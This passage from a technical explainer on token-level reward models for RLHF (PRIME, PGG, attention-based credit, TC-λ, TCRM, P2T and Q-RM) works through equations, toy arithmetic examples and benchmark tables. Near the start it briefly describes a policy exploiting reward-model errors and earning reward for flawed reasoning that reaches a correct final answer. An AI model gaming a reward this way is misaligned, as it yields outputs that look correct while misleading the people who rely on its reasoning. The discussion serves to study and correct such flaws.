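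The usual reply is that an independent check supplies the outcome labels. If the policy starts answering the pen problem with lists of numbers, the checker marks them wrong, and the next update lowers their reward. The more the policy exploits such an error, the more examples the reward model has to learn the correction from. PRIME also includes the checked outcome directly in the advantage, so the policy never depends on the learned score alone.

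The checker tests only the final answer. Suppose the policy writes "4 × 3 = 14. 20 − 14 = 8. Answer: 8." The two mistakes cancel out, so the solution counts as correct, and the update raises the reward model's total score for text that contains both. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to Cui and colleagues' method of the same name, compared rewarding a policy for the right answer alone with rewarding it only when a 120-billion-parameter verifier also judged the reasoning consistent. Checking the reasoning raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.1% to 41.7%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter version from 43.2% to 47.1%.

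Many tasks also have no independent check of whether an attempt succeeded. For SOTOPIA's conversations, iStar counts an attempt as good if it scores above 6 out of 10 for reaching the agent's goal. If a language model gives that score, the reward model can learn the language model's errors along with its preferences, and further updates will reinforce them.

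## Separate scoring heads with an output at every token

In the decoder networks that most language models use, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. A developer can apply the same scoring head, a linear layer, at every position and get a score for every partial answer in one pass. Most reward models use only the last score, and with ordinary training the earlier ones are close to useless.

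### Why the earlier outputs are noise

The head scores token $t$ as $r_t = w \cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state at that token and $w$ holds the head's weights. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only $r_T$, the score at the last token. Its gradient reaches earlier hidden states because the last token draws information from them, but it only trains them to store information that is useful at the last position. It doesn't train the scores at earlier tokens to be meaningful on their own. So after "4 × 3 = 14", the network may well represent the error and still output a high score.

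In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) compared scores halfway through the preferred and rejected answers to see how often the preferred one scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Standard reward models built on Qwen3 networks of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were right 48–52% of the time, and those with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 60%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score typically changed by about 2 points from one token to the next. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point gap between two finished answers means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

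Text classifiers trained only at the last token can also do poorly on partial text. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, trained a small classifier this way and tested it on the first four tokens of each text. On the topic dataset OHSUMED, it was right 16.7% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common topic (16.0%). A classifier trained at every token reached 30.5%. The last-token classifier did better on the news dataset AG News, where it reached 54.4% compared with 25% for guessing.

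Cobbe and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in their verifiers by copying each solution's right-or-wrong label onto all of its tokens. Preference data have no such label to copy, because they only contain comparisons between answers.

### Averaging token scores

One remedy is to make every output count towards the answer's score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, did this with a method that later papers call PGG. Their network gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, and the score of an answer with $T$ tokens is

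$$e = \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $C$ is the average length of the answers under comparison. The training loss extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two answers.

Because the rewards are never negative, a plain sum would favour long answers. Ten tokens with a reward of 0.8 each add up to 8, while twenty tokens at 0.5 add up to 10. The average ranks the shorter answer higher. The team also tried a soft maximum, in which the token with the highest reward dominates, and a soft minimum, in which the token with the lowest reward dominates.

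Each choice reflects an assumption about how quality is spread over tokens, and the best choice depended on the task. For five-token prompts that steer a news classifier, the soft maximum worked best, since one keyword such as "Category" can account for much of a prompt's effect. For news summaries, the average worked best and the soft maximum worst. In arithmetic, where one mistake makes the answer wrong, a soft minimum seems the natural choice, much like PURE's rule of valuing an answer by its worst step, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on mathematics.

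Most of the benefit came from scoring individual tokens. When the team learned one reward per answer from the same preferences, the advantage over existing methods largely disappeared. These experiments used small models, but a note from January 2025 reports that the approach also worked with PPO and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, scoring 49.3 on Arena-Hard compared with 36.6 for whole-answer rewards. The follow-up work rewards short segments of text instead, because the team had come to regard single tokens as too fine a unit.

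Averaging token rewards does not resolve the ambiguity described at the start, because the loss constrains only the average, and different token rewards can produce the same average. Chen and colleagues' Q-RM has the same problem, since it takes token rewards from a separate model's logits and also trains on their average.

### Dividing the final score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and divide its final score among the tokens. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the shares from attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw information from other tokens. At the last token, the network's final layer assigns a weight to every token of the answer. ABC averages these weights over the layer's parallel attention heads, rescales them to sum to one, and sets

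$$r_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the token's weight. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so ABC costs almost nothing. It does require the policy and the reward model to split text into the same tokens.

Suppose the wrong pen solution scores −2, and the attention weights are 0.4 for the first 14 and 0.05 for each of the four tokens in "4 × 3 =". The 14 receives −0.8, which is sensible, but the four correct tokens also receive −0.1 each. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

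That sign is also partly arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. If training had produced scores 3 points higher, the same solution would score +1, and the 14 would receive the largest reward in it.

Chan and colleagues prove that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds because the shares sum to one, which keeps each answer's total proportional to its original score. Equal or even random shares would also leave the best policy unchanged if they summed to one, so the proof doesn't show whether ABC credits the right tokens.

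The experiments suggest that spreading the reward equally across tokens accounts for part of the gain. In a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average reward during training was 5.78 when the score arrived at the end, 6.44 with equal shares and 6.55 with ABC. Attention mattered more when GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, where the averages were 7.21 with the score at the end, 6.60 with equal shares and 8.32 with ABC. With longer reviews, training on a single final reward often became unstable, while every version that spread the reward stayed stable. A language-model judge preferred the ABC policy's dialogue answers to the ordinary policy's 69% of the time, but that comparison left out equal shares.

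*SCAR* (2025) criticises attention weights as a heuristic stand-in for importance and uses Shapley values instead. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory and divide a total among participants according to how much each one adds. In SCAR, the participants are segments of the answer.

### Training each prediction on later ones

Another approach trains the outputs to agree with one another over time. Copying the final label onto every token gives early tokens a noisy target, since the same prefix gets the label 1 in some solutions and 0 in others. Maystre and colleagues note that correct predictions satisfy

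$$p(y \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid s_{t+1})\,\big].$$

The prediction now should equal the average prediction one token later. Their loss, TC-λ, trains the prediction at token $t$ towards a mixture of later predictions and the final label $y$:

$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,y + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,p(s_{t+k}).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the label the target at every token, and setting it to 0 makes the next token's prediction the target, except at the last token, where the target is always the label. The idea comes from temporal-difference learning, which trains a value function on its own later estimates.

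Maystre and colleagues show the benefit in a toy problem with $W$ positions at each stage, where any position can lead to any position at the next stage. With enough data, the expected squared error at the first stage is $W$ times smaller than with copied labels. Paths cross, so a better estimate for one position improves the estimates for every position that leads to it.

Text doesn't have this structure because the state contains everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. If a network stored a separate number for each prefix, both methods would end up with the same estimates. Any benefit for language models must come from the network treating similar prefixes alike, and the researchers say their theory no longer strictly applies in that case.

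They did find gains in practice. After four tokens of a newsgroup post, TC-λ identified the topic 33.4% of the time, compared with 27.7% for copied labels, though the two methods were within a percentage point of each other on full texts. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier on school mathematics. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. Few solutions can contain an error that early, so the verifier was probably judging how a solution opens. Even so, starting twice as many solutions and dropping the lower-scoring half after ten tokens cut the tokens needed for a given accuracy by 23–33%.

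### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), the method that Nikulkov introduced in April 2026, brings this idea to preference data. The data contain no label to place at the end of an answer, so the reward model's own final score takes its place. The target for every earlier output is

$$r(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\,\big],$$

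the expected final score given the text so far. TCRM keeps the usual network, head and data, and adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for both answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{look}} = \sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \mathrm{sg}[r_T]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \mathrm{sg}[r_{t+1}]\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The lookahead loss has weight 0.01 and the smoothness loss has weight 0.1.

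The lookahead loss works because the single number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of outcomes is their mean. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to right pen solutions and 0 to wrong ones, and its training data have the same mix of solutions as the policy's answers. The ideal outputs are then:

| Text so far | Share of continuations that score 1 | Ideal output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
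| 4 × 3 = | 77% | 0.77 | |
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 95% | 0.95 | +0.18 |
| 4 × 3 = 14 | 5% | 0.05 | −0.72 |

The changes are exactly the ordinary advantages from the start. Weighted by how often each token occurs, they average zero.

The smoothness loss reaches the same values one token at a time. It pulls the output after "=" towards 0.95 in 80% of cases and towards 0.05 in the other 20%, for a mean of 0.77 again. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would also pull each output towards the one before it. If the neighbouring outputs stayed at 0.77 and 0.05, the best output after the 14 would be 0.41, so only half of the drop would appear at that token.

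Both losses are standard ways to train a value function. Lookahead matches the Monte Carlo method, which trains each estimate on the final return, and smoothness matches temporal-difference learning. Unlike a PPO critic, TCRM predicts its own final score. If that score overrates an answer, training will push the earlier outputs to overrate it too.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, smoothness alone at its usual weight raised halfway accuracy from 53.4% to 61.1%, lookahead alone raised it to 77.9%, and the two together raised it to 84.7%. Too much weight on either hurts the final score. Nikulkov also reports that removing the stop-gradient from the lookahead loss damages final accuracy faster, but the published numbers contradict this. At a weight of 1.0, final accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. At the weight TCRM uses, the stop-gradient made almost no difference.

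#### Comparison with other token-level scorers

Nikulkov trained four kinds of reward model on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs, holding out a tenth for testing. The log-ratio model is the implicit PRM with the DPO loss. Each cell gives percent accuracy at the last token, then halfway through the answer.

| Base model | Standard head | Log-ratio | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
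| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | not tested | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

TCRM keeps the standard head's final accuracy and makes the earlier outputs informative. The log-ratio model's final accuracy is 6 to 11 points lower at every size. Its halfway accuracy is higher than TCRM's on the smallest Qwen models and at 8 billion parameters. But the log-ratio model hardly improves with size, and at 32 billion it is about 11 points behind TCRM on both measures.

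The log-ratio models used different training software and a learning rate twenty times lower, so I would not read the columns as a pure test of architecture.

Nikulkov also had to adapt TC-λ to preference pairs, replacing its cross-entropy loss with a squared error. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with smaller batches, which may explain part of TCRM's jump between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

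Halfway accuracy is also weak evidence that a model can locate errors, since a model can do well by recognising early on the style of answer that the data prefer. Nikulkov offers individual examples of how scores respond to errors. In one, an answer listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 in place of 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow, while the standard head's scores fluctuate throughout. In an algebra solution that goes from $2y = 2$ to $y = 2$, the TCRM score stays flat for two correct steps and falls at the tokens that introduce the mistake.

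ProcessBench tests this more systematically, by asking a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Nikulkov retrained TCRM on the mathematics data behind the implicit PRM, using Llama 3.1 8B for both:

| Model | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM, general preference data | Whole answers | 23.7 |
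| ABC | Whole answers | 24.7 |
| Best log-ratio model | Whole answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM, mathematics data | Whole answers | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |

TCRM leads the log-ratio model by only 1.7 points, and the log-ratio model is better on the easiest problems. Changing the training data made a 21-point difference. The step-labelled models are far ahead, and size isn't the main reason, since the 7-billion-parameter version is nearly as good as the one ten times larger.

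On RewardBench 2, which tests scores for complete answers, TCRM scored higher than the standard head with Llama 3.1 8B (68.1 versus 67.3) and Qwen3 32B (74.4 versus 73.4), but lower with Qwen3 14B (71.1 versus 72.2). The log-ratio models scored between 52 and 54 at these three sizes.

#### One model as reward and critic

Because TCRM's outputs approximate a value function, the same network can supply PPO's final reward and replace its critic. Nikulkov tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. Using a frozen TCRM in both roles cut peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while scores from an independent reward model stayed similar. Another version, which trained a small LoRA adapter as the critic, saved as much memory but no time. A language-model judge preferred the LoRA version's answers in 33.7% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order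 in which the answers were presented.

So TCRM reduced the resources needed for training without improving the policy. One reason may be how these runs set each token's advantage, as the final score minus the critic's output just before that token. In the wrong pen solution, this gives −0.77 to the 14 and to each of the correct tokens "4 × 3 =" before it, but only −0.05 to the token after it. The critic's output therefore reduces the penalty only for tokens after the error. Using the changes in score directly would have put −0.72 on the 14 alone, but Nikulkov leaves that kind of dense reward to future work.

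#### An expected score depends on the writer

Nikulkov cautions that TCRM's outputs describe the expected outcome after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality". A sound but difficult opening gets a low score if the writers in the training data usually fail to finish it, and an opening with a mistake gets a high score if they usually correct it.

Preference data also distort the token scores. Suppose every training pair contains one right and one wrong pen solution from the usual policy. Half of the solutions are then right, so the ideal output after "4 × 3 =" is 0.50 instead of 0.77. It rises to 0.85 after 12 and falls to 0.02 after 14. These changes are +0.35 and −0.48, compared with advantages of +0.18 and −0.72 under the policy itself. The signs are the same, but the changes overstate the value of writing 12 and understate the harm of writing 14.

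The policy generating the text also changes during reinforcement learning. The frozen TCRM still worked in PPO, though that policy stayed fairly close to its starting point. When Nikulkov tested reward models on datasets they weren't trained on, accuracy halfway through the response fell by about as much as accuracy at the end, so the earlier scores seem no more sensitive to a change of data than the final one.

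Even on familiar data, the outputs only approximate the expected score. When a partial score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the earlier outputs moved in the right direction but not far enough. The score also often jumped at the end-of-sequence token, because until then the answer could still get better or worse.

### Extracting token rewards without training

A different option is to take an existing reward model and ask how much each token affected its score. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, do this with process reward models that score reasoning steps. Their method, P2T, defines a token's influence as the change in the step's score when a meaningless "null" token replaces it. Measuring this directly would take one pass through the model per token, so they estimate it from the gradient:

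$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

$E$ is the list of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input), $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ is that of the null token. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every token. P2T then adjusts the step's reward $R_s$ for each token:

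$$R_i = R_s + \eta\,w_i\,R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}.$$

Suppose the step "4 × 3 = 14" has a reward of −1. The 14 has 60% of the influence and the other four tokens have 10% each. With the default $\eta$ = 0.5, the 14 receives −1.3 and the others receive −1.05. The adjustment is mild, and like ABC it penalizes correct tokens in a bad step. The formula ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score. A version that used the sign of the influence did worse, perhaps because positive and negative influences within a step don't balance.

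P2T adds these rewards to the outcome-based advantage in GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with outcome rewards alone, 50.6% with step rewards added and 53.8% with P2T, so more than half of the gain came from redistributing reward within steps. That gain depended on the choice of null token. Accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token but 50.3% with the end-of-turn token, slightly below the 50.6% achieved without redistribution.

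In a separate comparison on mathematics and programming, P2T averaged 40.7%, compared with 36.0% for PRIME and 38.4% for SPRO, which computes log-ratio rewards from the policy itself. However, the supervision was unequal because PRIME learned from outcome labels alone, while Wu and colleagues started P2T from a model that others had already trained to judge reasoning steps. When they used the weakest of the three such models they tried on text, P2T's accuracy on the seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 53.8% to 50.0%.

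## Q-RM: a reward model decoupled from generation

PGG had already trained a separate network to score tokens from comparisons of whole answers. Chen and colleagues also wanted each score to have a precise meaning in their Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), presented at ICML 2025. They argue that each token's score can stand in for its optimal Q-value, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can use the score directly as the expected return without adding up later rewards.

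Policies trained with Q-RM did clearly better in mathematics than policies trained with competing reward models. Q-RM's derivation is less convincing than its results. Decoupling alone doesn't explain the gains, because other separate scorers did no better than log-ratio models.

### From maximum entropy to a loss on logits

Chen and colleagues begin with what they call a discriminative policy, $\phi$. It takes the text so far and one candidate token, and outputs a logit $Z(s,a)$. A softmax converts the logits of all candidates into probabilities:

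$$\phi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Z(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Z(s,a')}}.$$

Nobody samples text from $\phi$. Its purpose is to score tokens that another model has written.

The derivation uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns its reward plus $\beta$ times its entropy. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. The best policy under this objective satisfies

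$$\beta\log\phi^*(s_t,a_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t), \qquad Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

This is the token-level DPO result without the reference model. To connect it to preference data, Chen and colleagues define the score of an answer as its average token reward. The intermediate values cancel again, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\beta\log\phi^*(s_t^c,a_t^c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}\beta\log\phi^*(s_t^r,a_t^r) - \delta\right),$$

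where the chosen answer has $N$ tokens and the rejected one has $M$. Because of the averaging, the starting value no longer cancels completely, which leaves $\delta = V^*(s_0)(N-M)/(NM)$. This is usually small. For answers of 100 and 200 tokens and a starting value of 1, it is −0.005.

So far the formula closely resembles SimPO, which also compares average log-probabilities and subtracts a margin. Q-RM departs from it by removing the normalising sum in the softmax. Let $z_t$ be the largest logit at a position. Then

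$$\log\phi(s_t,a_t) = Z(s_t,a_t) - z_t - v_t, \qquad v_t = \log\sum_{a}e^{Z(s_t,a)-z_t}.$$

The term $v_t$ equals minus the log-probability of the most likely token, so it is zero when $\phi$ gives that token a probability of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that $v_t$ lies between zero and the entropy. For example, if $\phi$ gives 12 a probability of 0.8 and 14 a probability of 0.2, $v_t$ is 0.22 and the entropy is 0.50. They assume that the optimal policy is almost deterministic, which makes the entropy, and therefore $v_t$, close to zero, so they drop $v_t$.

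That leaves the largest logits and $\delta$, which they replace with a constant $\gamma$. The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t Z(s_t^c,a_t^c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_t Z(s_t^r,a_t^r)\right] - \gamma\right).$$

The main experiments use $\beta$ = 0.2 and $\gamma$ = 2, so the average logit of the chosen answer has to be 10 points higher than that of the rejected one for the predicted preference to reach 50%. When the two averages are equal, the loss is 2.13, compared with 0.69 without $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ pushes the network to separate the answers widely.

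### Using the logits in reinforcement learning

Q-RM stays frozen while the policy learns. In the REINFORCE version, it scores every token in a batch of the policy's answers, and the algorithm standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each token's standardised score then replaces the return:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, Z_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

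where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the wrong 14 in the pen solution scores −2 and every other token scores 0. REINFORCE then lowers the probability of the 14 and leaves the rest alone. In PRIME, by contrast, the correct tokens before the 14 shared its penalty.

In the PPO version, a critic learns to predict the standardised score of the next token from the text before it. The advantage is

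$$A_t = Z_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t) - \beta_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t) - V_\psi(s_t),$$

where $V_\psi$ is the critic's output and the middle term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the policy writes 12 with probability 0.8 and a score of +0.5, and 14 with probability 0.2 and a score of −2, an accurate critic outputs 0. The advantages before the penalty are then +0.5 and −2. PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines rewards and critic predictions from many later tokens. Chen and colleagues skip it because $Z$ is supposed to account for the future already.

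The Q-RM paper lists the critic among the method's limitations. In its theory, the baseline should be the average $Z$ under $\phi^*$, but calculating that takes a lot of compute, so the method trains the critic on the scores of the tokens the policy generates. The critic therefore learns the average under the current policy instead. This seems a minor problem, because any baseline that depends only on the preceding text leaves the expected update unchanged.

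They also acknowledge that REINFORCE treats relative scores as absolute returns. Suppose the token 12 scores 3 and the token 14 scores 2 after the same text, while the batch average is 0. Training on an answer containing 14 then makes that mistake more likely, even though 12 is the better choice. Over many samples, the updates favour 12 because its score is higher, but they are noisier than updates based on the difference between the two tokens' scores.

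### Are the logits Q-values?

The main theoretical result is that $Z$ and $Q$ deviate from their averages by the same amount:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_a\phi^*(s_t,a)\,Q^*(s_t,a) = Z^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_a\phi^*(s_t,a)\,Z^*(s_t,a).$$

As written, this holds for $\beta$ = 1. For other values, the right-hand side needs a factor of $\beta$, which makes no practical difference after standardisation.

A more serious issue is that the equation holds for any softmax policy. For any logits and any value function $V$, the policy is optimal by construction if $Q$ is defined as $\beta\log\phi + V$. An ordinary language model that writes 12 with probability 0.8 and 14 with probability 0.2 satisfies the equation with advantages of +0.28 and −1.11. A model that is bad at multiplication and reverses these probabilities also satisfies it, with an advantage of +0.28 for the wrong answer, 14. The equation guarantees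 only that the logits fit some reward, which may not be the one people care about.

A similar theorem applies to generative models, so logits can be interpreted as Q-values without decoupling. Pan and colleagues describe a proof by Li and others that the logits of a model trained only on next-token prediction are an optimal Q-function for a particular objective, provided that the training text comes from near-optimal experts.

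The connection to real preferences must therefore come from the training data, which constrain only the average logit of each answer, as in PGG. A two-token answer with logits of 3 and −1 has the same loss as one with logits of 1 and 1, although REINFORCE would treat their tokens very differently.

Q-RM lacks two safeguards against ambiguity in how the reward divides among tokens. In a log-ratio model, the probabilities at each position must sum to one, which would determine the division given enough data. Q-RM drops the normalising sum, so more comparisons can't determine it. The second safeguard is summing future rewards. If a scorer gives +1 to the wrong 14 and −1 to a later token, an algorithm that sums them gives the 14 a return of zero. Q-RM's REINFORCE update treats the +1 as the complete return, which makes the error more likely.

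True Q-values wouldn't fit the loss well either. Compare two wrong solutions to the pen problem, using the ordinary Q-values from earlier and leaving out the final "Answer":

- "4 × 3 = 14. 20 − 14 = 6" has a Q-value of 0.77 for four tokens, about 0.05 for six, and 0 for the last. The average is 0.31.
- "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 9" has 0.77 for four tokens, about 0.95 for six, and 0 for the last. The average is 0.80.

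Both answers are equally wrong, so a reward for correctness should score them equally. Their advantages sum to −0.77 in both cases, but their Q-values score them differently. The exact derivation avoids this problem because the normalising sum turns Q-values into advantages. Replacing the largest logits with a constant removes that correction, and training then favours logits that behave more like advantages. This needn't hurt the policy, since an advantage is a Q-value with a baseline subtracted, but the name "Q-function Reward Model" implies that the model learns Q-values, which the loss does not ensure.

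Treating $\gamma$ as a constant is a rough approximation, because in the derivation it depends on the largest logits in each pair of answers, which change as the network trains. Chen and colleagues report that $\gamma$ varies slightly from pair to pair and that a fixed value gives stable results. They chose that value by trying 1, 2 and 5, so it is a tuned margin.

#### The evidence for low entropy

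Chen and colleagues support dropping $v_t$ by measuring an average entropy of about 0.078 per token on GSM8K solutions. If the finished scorer had the same average entropy, dropping $v_t$ could change the number inside the logistic function by at most 0.2 × 0.078 = 0.016, which is negligible next to the margin of 2.

However, the entropy measurement comes from Llama-2-70B-Chat before any reward training, so it describes how confidently a chat model predicts text. The final loss uses only the logits of tokens that appear in the answers, so it doesn't keep the entropy low during training.

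The assumption that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic is also hard to reconcile with an objective that rewards entropy. "4 × 3" and "3 × 4" are equally good openings, so the best policy would split its probability between them. One token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has an entropy of 11.5, which adds 2.3 points at $\beta$ = 0.2, more than the single point for a right answer. The optimal policy can therefore be nearly deterministic only if the token rewards heavily penalise almost every alternative. A KL penalty avoids this problem because the reference model makes most random tokens very unlikely.

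### What kind of output layer?

Chen and colleagues don't say which output layer produces $Z$. Their definition takes a state and one token as input, which suggests a scoring head that reads the hidden state after the token and outputs one number. But they also calculate entropies and largest logits over the whole vocabulary, which suggests they kept the language-model head.

The case for the approximation depends on the choice of head. With a one-number head, computing the normalising sum would mean evaluating each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary at every position, so there is good reason to drop the sum. A language-model head produces all those logits in one pass, and ordinary text training computes the same sum at every step, so dropping it would save very little.

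Q-RM uses a language-model head, which starts with the chat model's own next-token logits, whereas a new scoring head starts with random weights. Even before preference training, Q-RM would therefore give high scores to tokens to which a 70-billion-parameter model assigns high probability. Rewarding a 3-billion-parameter policy for those tokens partly trains it to imitate the larger model. A log-ratio reward removes this effect by dividing by the starting probabilities.

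A useful control would be a policy trained with the raw logits of Llama-3-70B-Instruct as its reward, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. Such a reward is plausible, because Pan and colleagues describe methods that extract token rewards from ordinary language models without preference training.

Q-RM's training counts as decoupled from generation with either output layer. Q-RM can also raise one token's score without lowering another's, which a probability model can't do. But if $Z$ comes from the language-model head, Q-RM has the architecture of an ordinary language model, and only its training separates scoring from generation.

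### Results in mathematics

Chen and colleagues built their preference data from the training problems of GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They collected 108 answers per problem from nine types of Llama and Qwen models and paired right answers with wrong ones. Filtering left 45,364 pairs for GSM8K and 94,941 for MATH.

All the reward models in the main comparison started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and were trained on the same pairs. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote one answer per problem. The table gives the average percentage of GSM8K and MATH test problems solved in one attempt. The policy averaged 45.33% before reinforcement learning.

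| Reward model | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| ORM, one score per answer | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| ABC, final score divided by attention | 46.72 | 45.81 |
| PGG, separate token scores | 48.53 | 47.08 |
| Log-ratio trained with cross-entropy | 47.00 | 46.70 |
| Log-ratio trained with DPO (DPO-RM) | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

Policies trained with Q-RM beat those trained with DPO-RM on average across GSM8K and MATH, by 4.56 points with PPO and 5.73 with REINFORCE. Q-RM came first on both benchmarks with both algorithms. With PPO, the Q-RM policy solved 72.2% of GSM8K and 33.0% of MATH, compared with 68.7% and 27.4% for the DPO-RM policy.

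But separate scorers as a group did not beat log-ratio models. PGG was half a point ahead of DPO-RM with PPO and half a point behind with REINFORCE, while ABC was behind in both. Like Q-RM, PGG has its own network and trains on average token scores, so something other than separation must account for most of Q-RM's lead over it. PGG passes its logits through a function that keeps the token rewards positive, while Q-RM uses the raw logits, adds a margin and treats each score as a complete return. Chen and colleagues vary model size but don't test these differences one at a time.

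The tuning may also have favoured Q-RM, which was tested with three values each of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, while the other reward models used the settings recommended in earlier papers. The mathematics results have no error bars.

#### A weak PPO baseline

An unusually low discount factor probably held back the ORM under PPO. Chen and colleagues report using 0.9, which means a reward at the end of an answer counts for only 12% of its value twenty tokens earlier and 0.5% fifty tokens earlier. The ORM gives its only score at the end, so that score has little effect on the start of a solution. Q-RM scores each token directly and doesn't depend on propagating a reward back through the answer.

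This may be why PPO with the ORM gained only 1.4 points on average and left the policy slightly worse on MATH than before training. Chen and colleagues use this run as the baseline for the 5.85-point gain over the ORM that they highlight in their abstract. A stronger comparison is RLOO, which also used ORM scores and averaged 50.25. Q-RM beat it by 2.3 points with PPO and 3.0 with REINFORCE, even though RLOO sampled four answers per problem.

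Q-RM also has an advantage over RLOO when the policy gets several attempts at a problem. On MATH, RLOO improved the policy's first attempts but cut its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts from 55.5% to 47.4%. PPO with Q-RM raised that chance to 64.2%, and PGG raised it to 62.7%. On GSM8K, PGG was only 0.6 points behind Q-RM with 16 attempts. So PGG's token scores also helped the policy find right answers, but less often on the first try.

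#### Models of equal size

To test whether Q-RM's gains depend on knowledge that only a model much larger than the policy has, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter models as both policy and reward model. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for MATH, with REINFORCE in both cases. Q-RM again beat DPO-RM and the ORM. It also led on GSM8K with PPO when they replaced the 3-billion-parameter policy with smaller and larger ones.

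The equal-size runs make it less likely that Q-RM works mainly by teaching a small policy to imitate a large scorer. Stronger models were still involved, because the preference data included answers from models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues still recommend a large scorer because, they argue, dividing credit among tokens is harder than judging whole answers.

### The 12-fold and 11-fold speedups

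According to the abstract, policies converged 12 times as fast with Q-RM as with the ORM on GSM8K, and 11 times as fast as with a step-level PRM on MATH. Both figures count the samples used to train the policy, so on GSM8K, PPO with Q-RM needed about a twelfth as many samples to match the accuracy of PPO with the ORM. The figures don't measure elapsed time or total computation, and they exclude the training of the reward model. The discounting problem also affects the 12-fold figure, since a policy learns slowly when the reward hardly reaches most of its tokens.

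The step-level PRM is a stronger baseline because it was trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual reasoning steps. The Q-RM policy peaked at 31.6% on MATH and the PRM policy at 28.2%, which is a good result for a method that needs no step labels. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring tokens instead of steps, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions as well as different labels. Q-RM's pairs came from nine relatively recent types of models, while PRM800K is older.

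### Reading comprehension and general instructions

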